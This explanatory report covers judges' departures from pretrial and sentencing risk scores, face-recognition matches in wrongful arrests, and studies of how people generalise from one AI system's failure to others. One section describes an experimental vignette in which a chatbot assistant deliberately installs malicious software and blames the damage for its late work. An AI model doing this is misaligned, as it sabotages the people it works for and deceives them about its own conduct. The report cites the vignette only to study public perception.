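Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive leniency, and the scores account for only part of that gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so the gap would have been 3.3 points even if judges had always followed the recommendation.

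### An invented example with equal scores

Two groups with identical risk scores can be detained at different rates if judges depart from the score's recommendations differently for each group. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants, and the score recommends release without money bail for 800 in each group. Judges set money bail for the other 200. Half of the people given money bail cannot afford it and stay in jail.

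| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a recommendation of leniency | 800 | 800 |
| Judges refuse the leniency | 200 (25%) | 320 (40%) |
| Detained after a refusal | 100 | 160 |
| Detained without a recommendation | 100 | 100 |
| **Total detained** | **200** | **260** |

If judges had always followed the recommendation, they would have detained 100 people from each group. Because they sometimes departed from it, they detained 200 people from group A and 260 from group B, a difference of 30%.

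The table cannot show why the judges refused leniency more often in group B. They may have distrusted low scores for members of that group, or the two groups may have lived mostly in different counties, where judges followed the recommendation at different rates. For example, judges might have followed it 80% of the time for everyone in one county and 55% of the time for everyone in another. If 640 of the 800 people in group A and 160 of the 800 in group B lived in the first county, and the rest lived in the second, judges would have refused leniency to 200 people in group A and 320 in group B, the same numbers as in the table.

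The judges could also have known something the score left out. Suppose they refused leniency only to defendants who had threatened a witness, and 200 people in group A and 320 in group B had done so. The judges would then have applied the same rule to everyone.

### What the Kentucky records can rule out

Differences between judges explain most of the racial gap in Kentucky. In a direct comparison, the recommendation helped Black defendants 8 percentage points less than it helped white defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the recommendation differently, the gap shrank to about 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, but in a handful more than 30% were. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every 10-point difference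 in share.

This makes it less likely that individual judges routinely treated Black and white defendants differently, but it does not rule out racial bias. A judge who distrusts leniency because many local defendants are Black might refuse it to everyone. White defendants in that county would be worse off too, so a comparison within the county would show no racial gap. Albright suggests a related explanation, that judges in racially mixed places expect the recommendation to give them less political protection. However, the link between a county's racial mix and its judges' behaviour was no longer statistically significant when Albright controlled for whether the county was rural, so something else about more populous counties may explain it.

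Judges also knew details of the alleged offence that the score did not include, but they had heard such details before June 2011 too, when Black and white defendants with the same score received leniency at similar rates. The defendants were not on the phone call, so their manner or appearance could not have influenced the judge directly. Albright also controlled for the charge and most of the individual risk factors.

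Hidden facts could explain the new gap only if they began to matter more after the law changed. For example, judges who had demanded money from most defendants might now demand it only if something in the police account worried them, and such details might be more common in cases with Black defendants. The timing makes this explanation less convincing but does not rule it out.

The hardest possibility to test is that judges departed from the score because it was wrong. A person in jail cannot miss court or commit a new offence in the community, so court records do not show whether detention was necessary. Researchers can partly solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then receive similar defendants, so researchers can use the extra people the lenient judges release to estimate how some of those the strict judges detained might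 have behaved. This method would not explain the differences between Kentucky's counties, because judges there usually stay in one county, and defendants differ from county to county.

A score can also contain errors that affect one race more than another. For example, it may count past arrests, which partly reflect where police patrol. A judge who was more lenient with Black defendants than their scores suggested might be correcting for such errors, so departing from the scores equally often for each race would not necessarily be fair either.

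### Exceptions to the score in Virginia

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested more directly whether judges' departures reflected better information about risk. From July 2002, Virginia's courts scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions. The state set the cut-off to identify the lowest-risk quarter, for whom it recommended probation, another alternative to jail or, in more serious cases, a shorter jail term instead of prison.

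The researchers used records of felony sentences across the state. They first compared people whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-off, since these people were very similar. Those who just missed the recommendation for a lighter punishment were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation therefore affected sentences, but judges followed it in only 44% of cases. They also gave the lighter punishment to 16% of people for whom the score did not recommend it.

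Virginia judges must give written reasons for any sentence outside the state's guidelines. But the recommendation only added a lighter option to the permitted range, so a judge could apparently ignore it without giving a reason. This makes departures from the recommendation harder to interpret. Prosecutors were also responsible for some of them, because most convictions came from guilty pleas and the two sides had often agreed on the sentence.

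Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's effect on racial gaps by comparing sentences in the two years before and after its introduction, using people not eligible for scoring as a comparison group. They found no statewide change in these gaps, but they could not rule out an increase of up to about 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

In the courts where the recommendation seemed to have the most influence, the gap did grow. Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to those of white defendants. Their chance of going to jail or prison rose by about four percentage points, though this result was not significant at the 5% level. Both results are tentative because the researchers chose these courts using rough estimates of how each judge responded to the cut-off. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores and part from how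 judges used their discretion.

The exceptions judges made in Virginia also followed a different pattern from those in Kentucky. When the score did not recommend leniency, judges were about three percentage points less likely to give the lighter punishment to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. There was no statistically significant difference between Black and white defendants when the score did recommend leniency.

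Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges were correcting the score by building a second risk score, using machine learning on older court records. If judges could recognise risks that the official score missed, they should have been harsher with people whom the second score rated as riskier. The researchers found no such relationship. This is evidence that judges were not correcting errors, but the second score also relied on court records, so it could not capture what a judge noticed in the courtroom or learned from a lawyer.

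Some departures had little to do with predicting risk. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give the lighter punishment to people under 23 than to older people with the same score. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but courts have traditionally treated them as less responsible for their actions. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction but think prison would be unjust.

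Forcing judges to follow the score would have removed this leniency. In a simulation of full compliance, young people's chance of going to jail or prison rose by 15 points relative to older people, while the actual rise was 4 points. Black defendants' chance rose by 3.7 points relative to white defendants, though this result depended on how the researchers defined compliance. The abstract of the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), repeats the warning about young people but gives no result about race.

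Virginia's separate score for sex offenders provides some support for Albright's idea that recommendations protect judges from blame. The state used the score only to permit longer sentences for higher-risk offenders, yet sentence lengths for rape fell by about 24% overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

Another study of Virginia gives a less favourable picture of racial disparities. *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), a Tulane University press release, describes research on more than 50,000 convictions. The researchers found that the recommendations reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, but that judges appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Both findings can be consistent with the earlier study, which found no statewide change, because discrimination can persist without the score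 making it worse.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

A randomised trial can show whether giving a judge a score changes the racial gap, because hidden facts about defendants should be equally common, on average, in cases with and without the score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported early results from 1,891 cases in such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen subset of these cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on nine risk factors, before deciding whether to require cash bail.

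Imai and colleagues found that the risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and little effect on existing racial differences. There were some signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but the researchers treat this evidence as suggestive because the data were preliminary.

The trial gives better evidence than the Kentucky or Virginia records about what a score adds to a racial gap, but it does not show whether the judge's remaining departures were biased. It also covered only one county, so it could not have detected a gap like Kentucky's, which came mostly from differences between places. And a judge who barely responds to a score has little room to respond to it differently for Black and white defendants.

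In a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that decisions based on the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge's. Green and Chen's participants lost accuracy by departing from their score, but in Dane County the judge's own judgement seems to have been worth keeping. A court that made judges follow the score to prevent unequal exceptions could therefore have ended up with worse bail decisions.

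## Police and face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition before an arrest, whereas judges see risk scores after one. A match can be the only reason the police suspect someone. Official guidance usually treats a match as only a lead. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, for example, a match is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. An examiner, a detective, a witness or a judge could therefore catch a false match before an arrest, but the match can also influence each of them.

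### From a camera image to a list of lookalikes

The search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software compares it with a database of photographs, such as mugshots or driving licences, and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains closer lookalikes. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, a system run by a Florida sheriff's office held tens of millions of photographs at its peak in 2021, and more than 260 agencies could search it.

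An examiner then compares the probe image with the candidates and decides whether any of them shows the same person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this step with staff who check Australian passport applications for fraud. In each trial, participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight candidates that commercial software had selected from more than a million passport photographs. In half the trials, one of the eight was an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

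| Participants | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff, who check candidate lists every day, scored slightly below the 50% that someone would have got by always answering "not there". Staff with more years in the job were no more accurate.

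The specialists were as likely as everyone else to miss an applicant who was on the list, but they chose the wrong face less often. Avoiding wrong choices is the more valuable skill in policing, because a wrong choice puts an innocent person under suspicion. With only seven specialists, the study could not show whether training had made them better or whether people already good at the task had become specialists.

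The researchers put the candidates in random order, so participants could not defer to the software's ranking. The participants' errors therefore show how hard the task is even without that ranking, and are not evidence of automation bias. Police examiners may have more than 18 seconds, but they often work with much worse images than passport photographs.

### How a stated verdict changes the comparison

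Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how learning of an earlier decision affects people's judgments of faces. They analysed answers from 343 members of the public, who each judged 12 pairs of similar faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human. Every pair appeared with both labels, so half of the labels were wrong.

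| Label | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

False matches were 8 percentage points more common with the label "same person" than with "different people", but only 6 points more common than with no label. Most of the false matches would therefore probably have happened without the label.

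A label could cause errors by distracting people from the faces, or by changing how much similarity they require before they call two faces the same. To separate these explanations, the researchers used signal detection theory, which gives one measure for each:

Sensitivity = *z*(correct matches) − *z*(false matches)

Threshold = −½ × [*z*(correct matches) + *z*(false matches)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is how well people tell same pairs from different pairs, and a higher threshold means they need more similarity to call two faces the same person. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference that chance could explain. The thresholds were 0.05 and 0.27 respectively, a clear difference. The volunteers apparently still looked at the faces, but a "same person" label made them accept a weaker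 resemblance. If examiners react the same way, telling them to look harder may not help much.

Labels from a computer and from a human had nearly identical effects, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%). As in the Dutch experiments with predictions about teachers, people did not need special trust in machines to follow a wrong answer.

Instructions to ignore the label may not help either. In experiments by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it read "unresolved". They followed the labels even when told not to, according to a summary in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. As its title indicates, that paper found that people relied more on automation when they had to hurry.

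The format of the output also affects people's judgments. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues gave people output from a real system in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024). Those who saw only the system's verdict were as accurate as those who saw a similarity score, but they leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The system made no errors on these faces and no participant did as well, so people would have done best to follow it every time. That would be dangerous with a blurred image of someone who may not be in the database.

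### The other-race effect

People tend to recognise and tell apart faces of their own racial group more accurately than faces of other groups, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In *Multi-cultural cities reduce disadvantages in recognizing naturalistic images of other-race faces*, accuracy was 70.3% for own-race faces and 63.7% for other-race faces. An earlier study cited there found 76% and 66%. These figures come from individual memory tests, and the gap varies with the task and the people tested. It was weak or absent when participants saw the same photographs again, but clear for some groups when they had to recognise people in new photographs. An examiner who compares a camera still with an old mugshot has a similar task.

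The other-race effect does not depend on memory alone. In *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022) also found it when people compared faces directly, as an examiner does with both images on the screen.

The other-race effect is difficulty in telling apart the faces of people from another racial group. It is distinct from out-group homogeneity, which is a belief about how much a group's members vary. A detective could know that members of another group differ widely in their views and habits and still confuse two of their faces.

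Believing that people in another group look alike could give a detective a reason to distrust a match, because many innocent people would share the resemblance. Being unable to see the differences between two faces, without realising it, could have the opposite effect and make the detective more likely to take a lookalike for the culprit.

The other-race effect and group bias may still share some causes. In *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces*, the effect was smaller in people with more experience of the other race and larger in those with more implicit racial bias. Wang and colleagues doubt that group bias causes the effect, because people who recognized own-race faces well usually recognized other-race faces well too. This suggests that people use similar skills for both, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution from prejudice.

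White and colleagues' participants were right about 52.3% of the non-white applicants and 48.1% of the white ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants. If so, the make-up of a database can outweigh the other-race effect. A police database with a very large number of photographs of Black people could produce more convincing false matches for Black suspects, whatever the examiner's race.

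### What the detective, the witness and the judge see

By the time a match reaches a detective, it may be just a name and a photograph. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma. A bank investigator emailed a national list of police and private investigators a picture of the suspect in a series of Maryland frauds. Someone on the list ran a search that returned Williams. The bank investigator told police in one county that face-recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

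Detectives in those two counties did not know that the match came from software, so they could not discount it. They may also have thought that another police force had its own evidence. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike, as one would expect when software had chosen the face for its similarity. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

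A detective may next put the matched photograph in a line-up with pictures of other people and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. The software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit, while the other people in the line-up may not, so the witness's choice does not independently confirm the match. In a court brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2023, the ACLU (2024) argued that such an identification is inherently suggestive.

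An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that a match is right 70% of the time, and that a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance that the police have the right person to 93%:

(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.93

But if an innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, the chance rises only to 78%. A detective who treats the line-up as an ordinary one would expect about one arrest in 15 to be wrong, but more than one in five would be.

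Finally, a judge decides whether to issue a warrant, usually based on what the police have written. In a Cleveland murder case, the search had returned several people, but the police did not tell the judge that they had used face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The judge's review is meant to be an independent check, but it depends on what the police choose to disclose. This problem differs from deference to a machine, because the judge does not know that one was used.

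### Robert Williams in Detroit

Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, was the first person in the United States publicly reported to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false face-recognition match. Police investigating the theft of watches from a boutique ran an image from its security footage through face-recognition software, which wrongly matched it to his driving licence photograph. They also relied on a photo line-up, as they did in every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*.

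A detective then applied for an arrest warrant. Williams later alleged in a lawsuit that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for thirty hours, according to the background to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. Officers did not show him two images from the shop's footage until he had spent a night in custody. Jones (2026) reports that he told them, "No, this is not me." Police could have made this comparison before the arrest, and it might have cleared him.

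Williams sued in 2021. The city settled on 28 June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). In a statement carried by the local television station WXYZ, Detroit police said that general policies had guided officers at the time of the arrest and that the department had later written a policy specifically for face recognition.

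The settlement added stricter rules:

- Officers may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match plus a photo line-up held directly after the search.
- They may not hold a line-up unless independent evidence also links the suspect to the crime.
- Examiners must disclose facts that make a search less reliable, such as problems with the probe image, to detectives, courts and lawyers.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.

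The department must also audit past cases, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. Indiana has since put a similar restriction on arrests into state law.

The line-up rule probably matters most. A detective who is told only to corroborate a match may go straight to a witness, who may be misled by the same resemblance that produced the match. Evidence such as a phone's location or a stolen watch does not depend on what the suspect looks like. Warnings alone have often failed. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had been warned about relying on a match, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

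### The cases known by late 2026

In April 2024, Wessler counted at least seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States (*Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). In spring 2026, he and Yu named 14 people who had been wrongfully arrested. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more (reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*). But the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, so the total depends on which cases are included.

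The rising count does not show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common, because cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but her case appeared on the ACLU's list only in 2026. Other cases may never become public because defendants do not know that police used the software. The AI Incident Database, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests. Fewer than 7% of defendants learned that police had used face recognition. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures because they do not include the number of mistaken arrests.

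The known cases show police accepting matches despite evidence that the matches were wrong. The examples below come from Yu and Wessler, press reports and court filings, including the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). Some details are allegations that no court has tested yet.

| Person arrested | Police force that relied on the match | Evidence against the match |
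|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | Had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | Was eight months pregnant |
| Jason Killinger, 2023 | Reno, Nevada | Carried a valid licence in a different name from the suspect's |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Lived more than 300 miles away, though the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant |
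| Alain Vizcay Osorio, 2025 | Florence, Kentucky | Was at work in Nebraska |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | Was eight inches taller than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Fargo, North Dakota | Lived about 1,200 miles away |

In most of these cases, the police seem not to have looked for contrary evidence, or not to have given it much thought. Software at a Reno casino matched Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer in this case did see contrary evidence, Killinger's identification, but suspected him of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department.

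This is close to what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, because the officer had seen the evidence and explained it away. He also phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the man's identity. Consulting a second person did not prevent the arrest, which is relevant to laws such as the EU AI Act that require two people to verify a match. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

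In the Lipps case, two police forces apparently responded differently to the same match. According to Lipps's complaint, West Fargo police had a policy against relying only on a match, and they declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated this one. A detective in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo, in its answer to the lawsuit, acknowledged having no written policy and no training of its own. This suggests that a clear rule can make a difference, but it is only one case, and Fargo denies that its detective relied on the match alone.

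The detective in the Osorio case told the court that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report. Images in the case file suggest that Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. A grand jury still indicted Osorio, but prosecutors later dropped the charges.

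In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). At this early stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle what the detective had done.

### Why most of the people arrested were Black

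Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white. The cases do not establish that officers confused Black faces because of the other-race effect. No known account reports a measurement of the effect in the person who reviewed the match, and many do not give that person's race.

The software could produce the same pattern. Yu and Wessler write that several studies have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people. Even an examiner who checked every face equally carefully would then pass on more false matches for those groups.

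The racial makeup of wrongful arrests also depends on how often police use the software on each group. Suppose they run 300 searches for Black suspects and 100 for white suspects, and one search in 100 leads to a wrongful arrest in each group. Three of the four people wrongly arrested would be Black, even though neither the software nor the officers made more errors per search with Black faces. If the software also produced twice as many false matches for Black suspects and officers still accepted the same share of them, six of the seven people wrongly arrested would be Black.

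Officers could still add to the disparity, either because they cannot tell the faces apart or because they find a match more believable when it fits a stereotype. The second would be selective adherence. As in the Dutch benefits scandal, detecting it would require separate figures for each group, but police departments have little reason to publicise the matches they reject.

White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into the lists that staff check at work. To test directly for the other-race effect, a police department could also add lists that do not contain the culprit, with equally close lookalikes for Black and white suspects, and record which examiners pick an innocent person. If examiners made more of these mistakes with faces of another race, the other-race effect would be a likely cause. If they made more mistakes with Black faces whatever their own race, the department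 would need to look for another explanation.

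## How people generalise from one AI's failure to other AIs

A police chief who reads that one company's face-recognition software led to a wrongful arrest may start to doubt another company's software too. People can treat AI systems as a group and judge one by what another has done. Algorithmic transference is the tendency to generalise one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than one person's failure to other people. It could affect human oversight if overseers distrust a new system because of a different system's mistakes.

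### Failed algorithms and failed officials

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read about a serious mistake in a government service. Half read that an algorithm had made it, and half that a person had. One account, based on a real news story, described a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes for a different state, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

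| Participants | Type of decision | Another algorithm | Another person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people representative of the US population | Social security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people with a technology background | Benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
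| 201 parents and expectant parents | Family benefits | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| 200 people | Police work to prevent child abuse | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Most of these effects are small to moderate. With a *d* of 0.35, someone who read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than someone who read about a person in about 60% of random pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The ratings do not show how much the stories changed participants' views, because the studies lacked a comparison group that read about no failure. Participants may have already expected more mistakes from algorithms. In some studies, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, and the gap remained. This makes different starting expectations a less likely explanation, but participants could still have blamed algorithms for more than their share of those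 errors.

Longoni and colleagues' results may also have depended on their wording, since they mostly used the word "algorithm" rather than "AI". In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, people who had seen a system make a mistake gave it an average trust rating of 67.07 if the researchers called it an AI and 62.65 if they called it an algorithm.

### Why people expected algorithms to fail alike

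Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to out-group homogeneity, arguing that people see algorithms as an out-group and so assume they are much alike. They first had 300 participants rate how far algorithms or human workers belonged to the same group as they did. On a seven-point scale, algorithms averaged 1.86 and human workers 5.34. The difference is very large, but people would presumably give a calculator a low rating too, so it does not show that they think of algorithms as a rival group, as students might think of another university.

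Participants in the 502-person study also rated how similar such algorithms, or people who did the same work, were to one another. The average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through another variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure, or about 72%. However, participants rated similarity after predicting whether the second algorithm or person would fail, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their prediction.

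A further experiment with 403 people gives better evidence because it changed what participants believed. Half of those who read about an algorithm were told that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. Their average rating for a second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 for the other half. A similar message about people made almost no difference, so the gap between ratings for algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19.

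The message clearly reduced algorithmic transference. Longoni and colleagues say it eliminated the effect, but with only about 100 people in each group, the remaining gap could have been as large as half a point, similar to the gaps in the first three rows of the table.

General knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on the gap. People with a technology background showed the same gap as everyone else, and scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms did not predict its size. This is not very surprising, because someone can know how algorithms work without knowing whether Michigan and Arkansas use the same one.

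### Adding a human reviewer

Longoni and colleagues also tested whether human oversight changes the inference. Two groups read that an algorithm working alone had miscalculated disability benefits in Michigan. One group then rated the likelihood of failure for an algorithm that would make the final decision in Ohio, averaging 5.39. The other rated an algorithm that would assist a human decision-maker, averaging 4.30. A third group read about a person's failure and rated another person, averaging 4.60.

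Longoni and colleagues suggest that people do not see an algorithm and a human working together as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. That expectation may be misplaced, since manual checks did not prevent the false accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers present human oversight as a way to limit the loss of confidence after a failure, but announcing it could reassure the public even if the reviewers rarely notice errors.

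### Judging all AIs by one AI's wrongdoing

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether people also generalise from immoral behaviour. Unlike Longoni and colleagues, they included a comparison story in which nothing went wrong.

In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind on its work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software as normal. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, were to behave immorally. In the second experiment, 684 people read a similar story about an assistant called Ezal and rated AIs and humans in general.

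| Group that participants rated, from 1 to 7 | After the neutral story | After the immoral story | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, people generalised from both chatbot and human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the second, they generalised only from the AI. The immoral story also lowered their moral concern for AIs in general, but had no significant effect on their concern for humans.

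Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard because one AI's behaviour damaged the reputation of all AIs. But even after reading about the immoral AI, participants considered AIs in general less likely than humans to behave immorally, so the term could give the wrong impression of their views.

The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, though they did not test this explanation. Unlike the first experiment, the second gave the assistant a name, asked about much broader groups, and had everyone rate both AIs and humans. Any of these changes could have affected the result.

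People also know far more about humans than about AIs, so one more example should change their opinion of humans less. Suppose someone has known 100 people, 10 of whom behaved badly, and has used 10 AI systems, one of which behaved badly. One more bad example in each group raises the rate from 10% to 10.9% for people and from 10% to 18.2% for AI systems. Someone could therefore judge both groups by the same standard and still revise their view of AIs much more.

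### How much people expect AI to vary

Newer research has measured how consistently people expect a single AI to perform. This is different from how similar they think separate systems are, but it could affect how seriously they take one mistake. A mistake is more likely to indicate a lasting problem when the performer is usually consistent, because a mistake by an erratic one may be bad luck.

Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson summarise six studies on this question in EASP's conference programme *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). People expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's, and they revised their opinion of an AI more than their opinion of a human after the same improvement or decline. The difference disappeared when the researchers made the AI and the human seem equally variable. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected AI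 teammates to perform better than human ones on average, with less variation.

The evidence is mixed. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, described as coming from an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human. People may therefore learn faster from an AI's record in some tasks and from a human's in others.

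People also do not always treat AI systems as interchangeable. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated 14 AIs quite differently on qualities such as moral responsibility. Studies by Wingen and colleagues, also in the EASP programme, found that people trusted a language model more when its apparent politics matched their own. A familiar chatbot with a political reputation may seem more like an individual than an unnamed algorithm in a state benefits office does.

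### When generalising is justified

Whether someone generalises too much depends on how much the systems really share. No two benefits officers have the same brain, but two states can run identical copies of the same program. A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose system A has a serious fault, and someone wants to know whether system B has one too:

Chance that B is faulty = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

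Here *s* is the chance that A's fault lies in something that B shares, and *p* is the chance that B is faulty for some other reason. The figures below are invented, with *p* set at 10%.

| System B | *s* | Chance that B is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of A | 100% | 100% |
| A different product built on the same AI model | 50% | 55% |
| A separately built system | 0% | 10% |

If two AI systems are copies with the same model and settings, a well-informed person who sees one fail should expect the other to fail in the same way on similar cases. Some systems give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so two copies may share a tendency to make an error without making it every time.

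If two products share only an underlying model, a person needs to know why one failed before judging the other. If a benefits system failed because the model misreads tables, a competitor's product built on that model probably misreads them too. But if it failed because one state entered the wrong income limit, the failure is no reason to suspect the competitor's product.

People should judge a separately built system mainly on its own record, though another system's failure can still be informative to someone who knows little about systems of that kind. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that 10% or 50% of these systems are faulty, and so estimates a 30% chance that any one of them is. After learning that one is faulty, the newcomer should raise that estimate to 43% for the others. An expert who already knows that the rate is 10% should keep the same estimate.

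Systems from different companies may also have more in common than their buyers realise. For example, two companies could train hiring models on similar records of past decisions, and both models could learn the same prejudice. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that explanations from different generative AI systems fell within a fairly narrow range of meanings. This suggests that the systems were similar in some respects, but they could have agreed because they were right. To know how far to generalise from one system's failure, an organisation would need to measure how often the systems make the same mistakes.

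These distinctions weaken the claim in the subtitle of *Algorithmic Transference* that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be similar because agencies either develop their own or hire various contractors. But two states could hire the same contractor, and most participants were not told who had built the algorithms. When participants learned that the algorithms were different, they generalised less, as they should have. The experiments show that people generalise more from algorithms than from officials, but not that they generalise too much. A stronger test would be to tell some participants that the second system was a copy of the first, others that it used the same model, and others that it was unrelated.

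### How this differs from algorithm aversion

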